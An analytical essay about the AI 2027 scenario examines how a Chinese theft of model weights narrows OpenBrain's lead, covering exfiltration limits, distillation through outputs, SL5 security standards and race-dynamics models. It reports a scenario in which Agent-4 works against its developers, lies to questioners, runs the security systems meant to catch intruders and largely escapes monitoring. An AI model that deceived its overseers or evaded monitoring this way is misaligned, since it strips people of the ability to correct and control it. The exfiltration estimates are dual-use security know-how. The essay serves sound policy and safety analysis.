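The researchers' other method, named in their title, resembles Twenty Questions. A weak model drafts an answer and asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about it. Both sides run the same weak model, so both can reconstruct the questions, and only the ten one-bit answers have to cross the boundary. In their tests, this closed between 7% and 72% of the gap between the two models.

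But the top figure comes from only 12 mathematics problems, and the weak model did almost as well on them (67%) when it answered its own questions. Much of the improvement apparently came from letting the weak model think again.

Even a tight limit on outgoing data does little to protect the model's answers. At 10,000 words each, the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller model would come to 48 GB. That much data could leave OpenBrain in about ten hours at 1.3 MB a second, or in just over a month under RAND's much stricter cap. An intruder who could run Agent-3 and smuggle out its answers might therefore give DeepCent much of what reinforcement learning had added to the model, without taking the weights.

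### The links between training sites

OpenBrain can't apply the limit to the links between datacenters that train a model together, so it keeps them open and adds closer monitoring and an extra layer of encryption. The encryption should stop an outsider who taps the cable, but it does little against an intruder who controls a machine at either end. A strict limit at one site also does little if the weights can move at full speed to another site with a weaker limit.

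Companies may eventually be able to train across several sites with much slower links. Import AI (2025) describes a Google DeepMind method, Streaming DiLoCo, that cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100 without a noticeable loss of quality. The models in those tests had billions of weights, whereas Agent-3 has about ten trillion. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough to prevent a theft, because one per cent of the 100 GB a second that OpenBrain's datacenter could send out in February would still move 10 TB in under three hours.

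### DeepCent's isolated site

Dean expects DeepCent to start far behind OpenBrain and overtake it within two years:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain (WSL) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| DeepCent (WSL) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |

DeepCent's starting security level is low largely because leading Chinese companies chose to publish their weights, so anyone could download them without having to steal them. Many were still publishing weights in 2026, so Dean's figure for December of that year looks too high for real Chinese companies, at least for the models they release.

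In the scenario, the change comes from the Chinese government's decision in mid-2026 to merge the country's AI research. Its leaders fear American sabotage more than theft. By early 2027 they are moving researchers to an isolated zone beside DeepCent's largest datacenter. Later that year the site holds the equivalent of five million H100 chips, 60% of China's AI computing power. DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere for less important work.

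Keeping nearly everything in one place removes the need for fast links between cities, which are OpenBrain's most awkward weakness. American companies would find this hard to copy. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that no leading engineers wanted to move to the desert to work beside a datacenter. The Chinese government can presumably put more pressure on its researchers.

An isolated site still needs chip deliveries. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect smuggled chips to provide about 30% of the AI computing power that China adds in the year to mid-2026. DeepCent can't easily check who handled those chips on the way, and an American agency that knew the route could tamper with them.

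DeepCent's WSL is also a poor guide to its security, because it measures only protection against the theft of weights. The United States has little reason to steal a weaker model but good reason to disrupt its development. Dean puts DeepCent at WSL5 in December 2027, the same month that American attacks slow its research by 40%.

### WSL5 by the end of 2027

Dean thinks a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to get from WSL3 to WSL5. His dates are slightly inconsistent. The effort is partly a response to the theft in February 2027, so 12 months would end in February 2028, but his table puts both China and the United States at WSL5 in December 2027. He also writes that China gets there a few months before the United States.

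He polled security specialists on four related questions. The first two are from the November 2024 workshop and the others from the January 2025 session. Stargate is OpenAI's very large datacenter project:

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| No company will achieve SL5 voluntarily, without legal pressure and government help | 63% agreed, 19% disagreed |
| With AI security as the top defence priority and over $100 billion, SL5 would take less than six months | 22% agreed, 56% disagreed |
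| The Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, will meet SL5 before 2028 | 41.5% chance |
| If the government learns that China has stolen an AI with a perfect Cybench score, it will urgently raise security to SL5 within six months | 32.8% chance |

The first result supports Dean's assumption that OpenBrain needs the government, but he overstates the agreement by calling it a consensus, since ten of the 27 did not agree. The second is weak evidence about how long SL5 would take, because someone who expected seven months and someone who expected five years would both have disagreed with the statement.

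Dean bases his 12 months on the last result. That is reasonable if the chance of success is the same in each six-month period, because a 32.8% chance in six months then becomes 55% in a year. But the chance isn't constant for a building project. If the work takes at least two years, the chance of success in the first year is close to zero, however urgent the project is.

Dean also raises the 41.5% estimate, because AI advances faster and the government does more in the scenario than the specialists presumably expected. Some increase makes sense, since OpenBrain has AI systems that can find flaws and rewrite software. But the specialists were asked about a single cluster, whereas his forecast covers the leading American project, with datacenters across the country. On the other hand, WSL5 is easier to reach than SL5 if the attacker has only two months to copy the file. The polls are compatible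 with WSL5 by the end of 2027 in a world like the scenario's, but they don't suggest that it's likely in ours.

### Preparing for SL5

In March 2026, the task force that Thiergart co-leads published a first draft of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to make SL5 possible for leading laboratories by 2028 or 2029. A laboratory that had prepared properly should then be able to switch within six months of deciding to. The group's earlier target was May 2028, so the date may have slipped.

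The draft covers only work that has to begin years ahead, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and training staff. It is meant mainly for a laboratory close to fully automated AI research, which is OpenBrain's position in 2027. The weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Hardware would limit the data leaving each enclave. Like Redwood Research, the task force assumes the model is much larger than the output the laboratory needs. It says other protections will be necessary if that isn't the case.

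A laboratory could stay under the cap by removing the model's reasoning from its answers or sending out only summaries of results. The model could also write a plan for an experiment that less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. Researchers could still test new code on the wider isolated network, which partly answers the objection that SL5 would stop research.

The rules are much stricter inside the enclave. Nobody may write and run code interactively, and every program must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs. These rules would also apply to research on a model's internal workings.

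OpenBrain's links between training sites would break the standard. Each enclave must be in a single building or site, no network may connect it directly to another enclave, and any transfer above the cap must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules might make training across several sites impossible. They speculate that sites could instead exchange updates once a day by physical delivery. They leave open whether any long-distance connection can be secure against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

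Some of the necessary equipment doesn't exist yet, such as AI chips that protect a model's weights even from the computer they are installed in and from someone who physically attacks the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and Nvidia doesn't claim that they withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a laboratory that asked for them after a theft would get them too late.

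The government may also have to help vet staff, since Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are good enough against a state. The heads of security at OpenAI and several Anthropic staff contributed to the draft, though the task force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's original report, proposes a larger role for the government. Nevo calls for a national programme of two to three years, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. The government would begin with small prototype datacenters that can run models but not train them from scratch. These could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out after training to need protection. Full-scale facilities would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners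 would help run them.

Nevo argues that companies won't do this on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fall behind competitors if they spend more on security. The programme would develop the tools without requiring anyone to use them immediately, so it shouldn't slow research in the meantime. A two- to three-year programme that began in 2026 would finish in 2028 or 2029, the years the task force is aiming for.

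AI systems as capable as Agent-3 might shorten these schedules, particularly for software. They would speed up construction and chip manufacturing less, and OpenBrain would have only ten months between the theft and December 2027. So Dean's date is probably at least a year too early for a real company that began only after a theft.

Even on Dean's schedule, OpenBrain is only at about WSL 4.7 in mid-October 2027, when the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. A top-priority Chinese operation could still have a substantial chance of stealing the model. A company on the task force's schedule would be further from SL5 then, and could not assume that a model it had paused would be safe from Chinese theft.

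## How the theft makes warnings of misalignment harder to act on

When signs appear in September 2027 that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, the safety team wants to stop using it and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if less capable. The company's leaders are interested but object that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. Before the theft of Agent-2, DeepCent was six months behind.

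### From the theft to the vote

Besides shortening the lead, the theft makes the two governments more hostile to each other. In AI 2027, it strengthens the sense of an arms race, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Tensions rise further with the American cyberattacks and the military moves around Taiwan, where one company makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Many American officials would presumably then see a slowdown as a concession to a country that had just stolen from them.

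By August, the White House believes that the United States must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. It draws up plans to give OpenBrain the datacenters of other American companies and, as a last resort, to attack Chinese datacenters. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that escapes human control. Diplomats also consider a treaty under which both countries would halt research if someone found evidence of such an AI. The treaty would be useful to OpenBrain's safety team a month later, but the government prefers to increase the American lead, and China's overtures produce no agreement.

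The theft probably helped turn officials against a treaty, though AI Futures Project doesn't say so. Each side would have to trust the other not to continue AI development in secret, and China has just broken into an American laboratory. But the theft also gives the United States a reason to want a treaty, because China has more to offer by stopping when it is two months behind than when it is eight months behind.

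In October, the worried researchers tell the oversight committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that continuing to trust Agent-4 could lead to an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4 while the company continues at almost full speed.

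In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. By November, DeepCent has fallen three months behind. China's leader fears American power, and his safety researchers have made him fear misalignment too, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

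The same people argued in October that OpenBrain's two-month lead was too short for it to stop safely, and in November, when the lead was a month longer, that the lead made stopping unnecessary. These arguments are incompatible, which suggests that the two-month figure was partly an excuse for a decision that some of the leaders wanted anyway.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, which requires only two of its ten members to change their votes. The lead is still two months, but public pressure and the members' fears outweigh it. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, then questions isolated copies and catches them telling contradictory lies. That convinces the leadership to shut the model down. The replacement, Safer-1, makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

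By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the slowdown. Safer-2, which arrives in January 2028, is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so OpenBrain has lost about three months of progress. To restore the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February, OpenBrain's research multiplier is 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent.

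The government had planned for such a transfer since August, but the opponents of a slowdown don't mention it in October. They argue as though the United States could never regain a lost lead. With a large advantage in computing power, the country could withstand the loss of a two-month lead more easily than they claim.

### Safety staff and cybersecurity

The theft also weakens the people who would have to recognise a misaligned model. During the security clearances of May 2027, OpenBrain removes staff sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. Whistleblowers would presumably talk to journalists or Congress, not to Chinese intelligence, but the threat from China gives the company a reason to vet everybody, and the vetting also removes internal critics.

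AI 2027 doesn't specify how many safety staff leave, but OpenBrain has few to lose. Of the 200 employees who know Agent-2's full capabilities in January, only ten work on alignment, which means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. If three of those ten left, the company would lose nearly a third of its inside expertise on the subject. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has to quickly vet several dozen outside alignment researchers and bring them into the project, and the enlarged team finds the decisive evidence. The dismissals also don't stop the leak, since somebody gives the memo about Agent-4 to the press in October.

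*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more generally that a race takes time and resources away from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. This happens in the scenario, where the public first hears of Agent-4 from the leaked memo, after OpenBrain has already come to depend on the model.

OpenBrain also depends on Agent-4 to run its cybersecurity, because Agent-4 is better at hacking than any human and the risk of Chinese infiltration is extreme. Some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic, some attack it to find flaws, and others repair those flaws. A model that may be working against the company therefore controls the systems that should detect an intruder. Agent-3 also checks Agent-4's work, but Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that using 1% of OpenBrain's computing power for monitoring would cover only a tenth of Agent-4's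 computations, even with a monitor that uses a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4.

If OpenBrain stopped using Agent-4, it would have to give its security work to a weaker model while China still wanted to steal OpenBrain's weights. So the fear of another theft gives officials a reason besides the race to keep Agent-4 running. The first theft is probably only part of the reason Agent-4 has the job, though, because a company that owned the best hacker in the world would be tempted to use it for defence anyway.

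### What was in place before the theft

Many of the conditions for a bad decision exist before the theft. In late 2025, OpenBrain already wants to beat China and its American competitors. In January 2027, the group that knows about Agent-2 has one alignment researcher for every 14 people working to make models more capable. OpenBrain has also begun to hide what its models can do. Safety researchers had long warned that AI systems able to automate AI research would be especially dangerous, and in AI 2027 the company cites this danger as a reason not to inform the public.

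The rivalry between the governments also began before the theft. Agent-2's hacking ability had already moved AI from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities, and in mid-2026 Party members in Beijing had discussed a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. A longer lead would not by itself correct Agent-4's misalignment, which arises because its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and can't distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest.

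Even without the theft, the committee could have faced a misaligned model, with too few people to study it and executives who wanted to win. The theft mainly shortened the time OpenBrain could pause before DeepCent caught up.

### How long the lead would have been without the theft

Dean's forecast gives DeepCent a research multiplier of 4 in April 2027 and 10 in August, compared with 5 and 25 for OpenBrain. These figures allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that DeepCent is six months behind in mid-February 2027, that OpenBrain's progress is the same with or without the theft, and that the multipliers grow at a steady percentage rate between Dean's dates. It also assumes that a company's position in the race depends only on how much algorithmic research it has accumulated.

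On these assumptions, OpenBrain does about 12.5 months' worth of ordinary research in the six months before the theft. DeepCent needs to do the same amount to reach OpenBrain's mid-February level. If DeepCent's multiplier stayed at 1.5, it would do 12 months' worth by mid-October, just short of what it needs, so the American lead would be slightly over eight months.

DeepCent's multiplier would probably not stay at 1.5, because its own models would get better at research. The table therefore includes two less extreme cases. In one, the multiplier doubles by October. In the other, DeepCent repeats OpenBrain's progress exactly, six months later:

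| DeepCent from mid-February 2027 | Research by mid-October, in months at ordinary speed | American lead in mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, multiplier stays at 1.5 | 12 | 8 months |
| No theft, multiplier rises steadily from 1.5 to 3 | 17 | 7 months |
| No theft, same progress as OpenBrain six months earlier | 21 | 6 months |
| Theft, with Dean's multipliers | 79 | 1.5 months |

The last row checks the method by assuming that the stolen weights immediately make DeepCent equal to OpenBrain, which then pulls ahead again at the rates Dean gives. The result is slightly less than the scenario's two months. That makes sense, because in the story DeepCent needs about a month to run the model efficiently and doesn't obtain everything OpenBrain knows.

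Without the theft, DeepCent would have needed an average multiplier of almost nine from February onwards to be only two months behind in October. OpenBrain, with twice as much computing power, doesn't reach that level until about June. So the scenario's two-month lead is hard to explain without the theft or something nearly as useful to China.

An estimate of six to eight months may still be too high. Even without the theft, China's last spy would presumably have passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, and distillation might also have helped DeepCent. The United States would also have had less reason to sabotage DeepCent, though the sabotage has only a small effect before October. A lead of five to eight months seems a reasonable guess.

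Acting on the warning sets OpenBrain back about three months, which is more than its lead after the theft. With a six-month lead, it could have spent the same three months on a more transparent model and still been about three months ahead, without needing to take over its competitors' computing power first. This holds only if nobody steals Agent-4 while it is out of use, so OpenBrain would still need good security to benefit from the longer lead.

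### When a narrower gap lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

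Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth the risk if *s* − Δ is at most *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/*e*.

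A narrower gap lowers safety only when the gap is smaller than the enmity. Otherwise the leader can take every precaution and still win. The table gives the chance of disaster for two gaps, the second a third as wide as the first, like a lead that shrinks from six months to two:

| | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gap of 0.2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |

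The theft of Agent-2 narrows the gap and probably increases the enmity. If both changes were as large as the table allows, the chance of disaster would rise from 0% to 78%. These numbers are illustrative, because the gap in the model is a difference in capability, and nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into a difference in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, and if both capabilities are public, it is 42%. A theft gives the thief a detailed view of the leader's capability, and the leader then knows roughly what the thief has. In the model, though, public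 knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and precautions greatly weaken a team's competitive position.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a lot. Every team has the same enmity towards every other, and the teams know exactly how safe they are. They also go straight to their final choices instead of reacting to one another over time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster affects all the competitors equally, which fits human extinction better than an accident in one country.

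The model's most important omission, when applied to AI 2027, is uncertainty about safety. A team in the model knows its exact chance of causing a disaster, so it could learn nothing new from a warning, whereas OpenBrain's committee disagrees about whether Agent-4 is dangerous at all. The model helps explain why a team with a narrow lead might knowingly accept more risk, but not how people interpret ambiguous evidence when they would prefer to continue.

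### Trust, visibility and falling behind

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when competitors can stop racing. In the model, two firms start level and advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. While either firm continues, both risk a disaster that would destroy their profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when its rival stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow.

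The firms may race until disaster strikes if the news travels too slowly or if they don't trust each other. Each firm thinks there is some chance that its rival will never stop. If that chance seems high enough, both race to disaster in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither firm could do better by changing its plan. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection doesn't always help in that case, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

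Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may also apply to the United States and China. If so, the theft makes a joint halt less likely by reducing trust. The United States would also struggle to confirm that DeepCent had stopped, because most of DeepCent's work is done at an isolated site, though China began building it before the theft. The two firms in the model start level, so it can't show how much a lead matters. It still suggests that OpenBrain could stop even with a two-month lead, if each side could check on the other and believed that the other would stop too.

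A similar problem arises in December of AI 2027's slowdown ending. Both countries have worked on ways to verify an agreement, and their engineers think these would work. But the two governments reach no agreement, because neither is convinced that these methods can guarantee the other side's honesty, and neither wants to look as though it is giving in.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development, move 1.5 steps and get a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The game lasted at least five rounds,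 and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In further analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

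This fits the idea that a shorter lead makes people less careful, but the evidence is weak. The effect of being ahead was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the researchers had not planned to test it. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas OpenBrain's committee may be risking everyone's lives. The estimates also suggest that a lead doesn't make players more careful if they have just made an unsafe choice. By October, OpenBrain has been taking risks for months, so it may resemble those players more than the careful ones.

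### Would a longer lead have changed the decision?

Fear of China might have made the warnings hard to act on even without the theft. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of coming second can dominate both sides' decisions. Because a disaster would hurt both equally, its size cancels out when each compares racing with waiting, so they race however terrible it would be. If leaders reason this way, a six-month lead won't reassure them much more than a two-month lead. AI 2027 offers some support for this, because the President refuses to stop in November even though the lead has grown and China is asking for a deal.

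The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, so two members changing their votes would change the outcome. A member who is unsure about Agent-4 could reasonably vote to continue if a three-month slowdown would put China ahead, and vote to slow down if it wouldn't. The theft could therefore decide the outcome even if it had no effect on most of the committee.

The argument in *Strategic Preemption* also depends on how bad the leaders think it would be to come second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing, which it describes as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If a misaligned AI would defeat the country that built it, winning the race to build one is worth nothing. The committee's underlying disagreement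 is about how likely this is, and a longer lead would give OpenBrain time to find out.

A longer lead allows a company to slow down but doesn't make it want to, and it might even encourage OpenBrain to go faster or relax. Before the theft, OpenBrain is six months ahead and still has only ten alignment researchers in the inner group. It has less reason to worry then, since Agent-2 is mostly aligned, but it makes little use of the time to prepare for more dangerous models. In November of the race ending, its leaders treat an extra month of lead as a reason to continue.

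The theft makes the warning more important. A long lead and a good warning together could have been enough, while either alone might achieve little. In October the committee has a fairly good warning, though not proof, but because of the theft it no longer has time to investigate without risking the lead.

The slowdown ending begins with the same theft and the same two-month lead as the race ending, yet humans keep control. This is useful evidence that a theft doesn't make disaster inevitable. It is little evidence of how likely a slowdown would be, because the AI Futures Project first wrote the race ending as the most plausible continuation, and then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same point.

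In AI 2027, OpenBrain loses its lead because of the theft, and the government has to merge the leading American companies to restore it. In February 2028, the President could use the recovered lead to negotiate, but he chooses a strategy of "We win, they lose", and both countries begin to build robot economies under AI direction. The race continues even though OpenBrain has a more trustworthy model by then.

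China is in a similar position in this ending. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned in the same way as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It adopts an alignment method that seems to work and doesn't reduce performance much. The theft narrowed the gap without putting DeepCent far enough ahead to be careful, so it made caution harder for both companies.

### What happened in 2026

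No theft of leading weights has been confirmed, and the best Chinese models still appear to be several months behind, so real American companies are closer to OpenBrain's position before the theft than after it. If competition already keeps them from pausing, that supports the view that fear of a rival is enough to prevent a pause, even without a theft.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Fudenberg and Koh, who use the exchange to motivate their model, report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer a pause but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both men had commercial reasons to present themselves as careful people in a difficult position, but their answers match what the model predicts for firms that would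 stop only if their competitors did too.

Later that year, however, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for its competitors, so competition evidently doesn't rule out every pause. But OpenAI had much clearer evidence than OpenBrain's committee, because another company had suffered a real attack. Two weeks is also a small part of a lead of several months, whereas OpenBrain's slowdown sets it back about three months.

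Anthropic said in August that it didn't intend to release a more capable internal model. This is weaker evidence of restraint, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to race, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

In September 2026, the President and six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Outside auditors could help with the problem of visibility if they could confirm to one company that another had stopped. But the accord doesn't bind any Chinese company, so it would not answer the objection that OpenBrain's committee hears in October.

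*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies an economic model of racing to the accord, also suggests that competition is only part of the problem. It divides the incentive to race into three parts: companies value the near future more than the distant future, they don't bear all the harm from a disaster, and they want to win the contest. A theft mainly affects the third. The other two could lead even a company with no close rival to go too fast.

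Evidence from 2026 suggests that the theft would matter less than the scenario might lead readers to think. Competition made company leaders reluctant to stop alone even when the American lead was several months, and one company paused anyway when the danger was obvious and the pause was short. A theft would matter most when the evidence of misalignment is ambiguous and investigating it would take months. A company could investigate for three months and remain ahead if its lead were seven months, but not if it were two.
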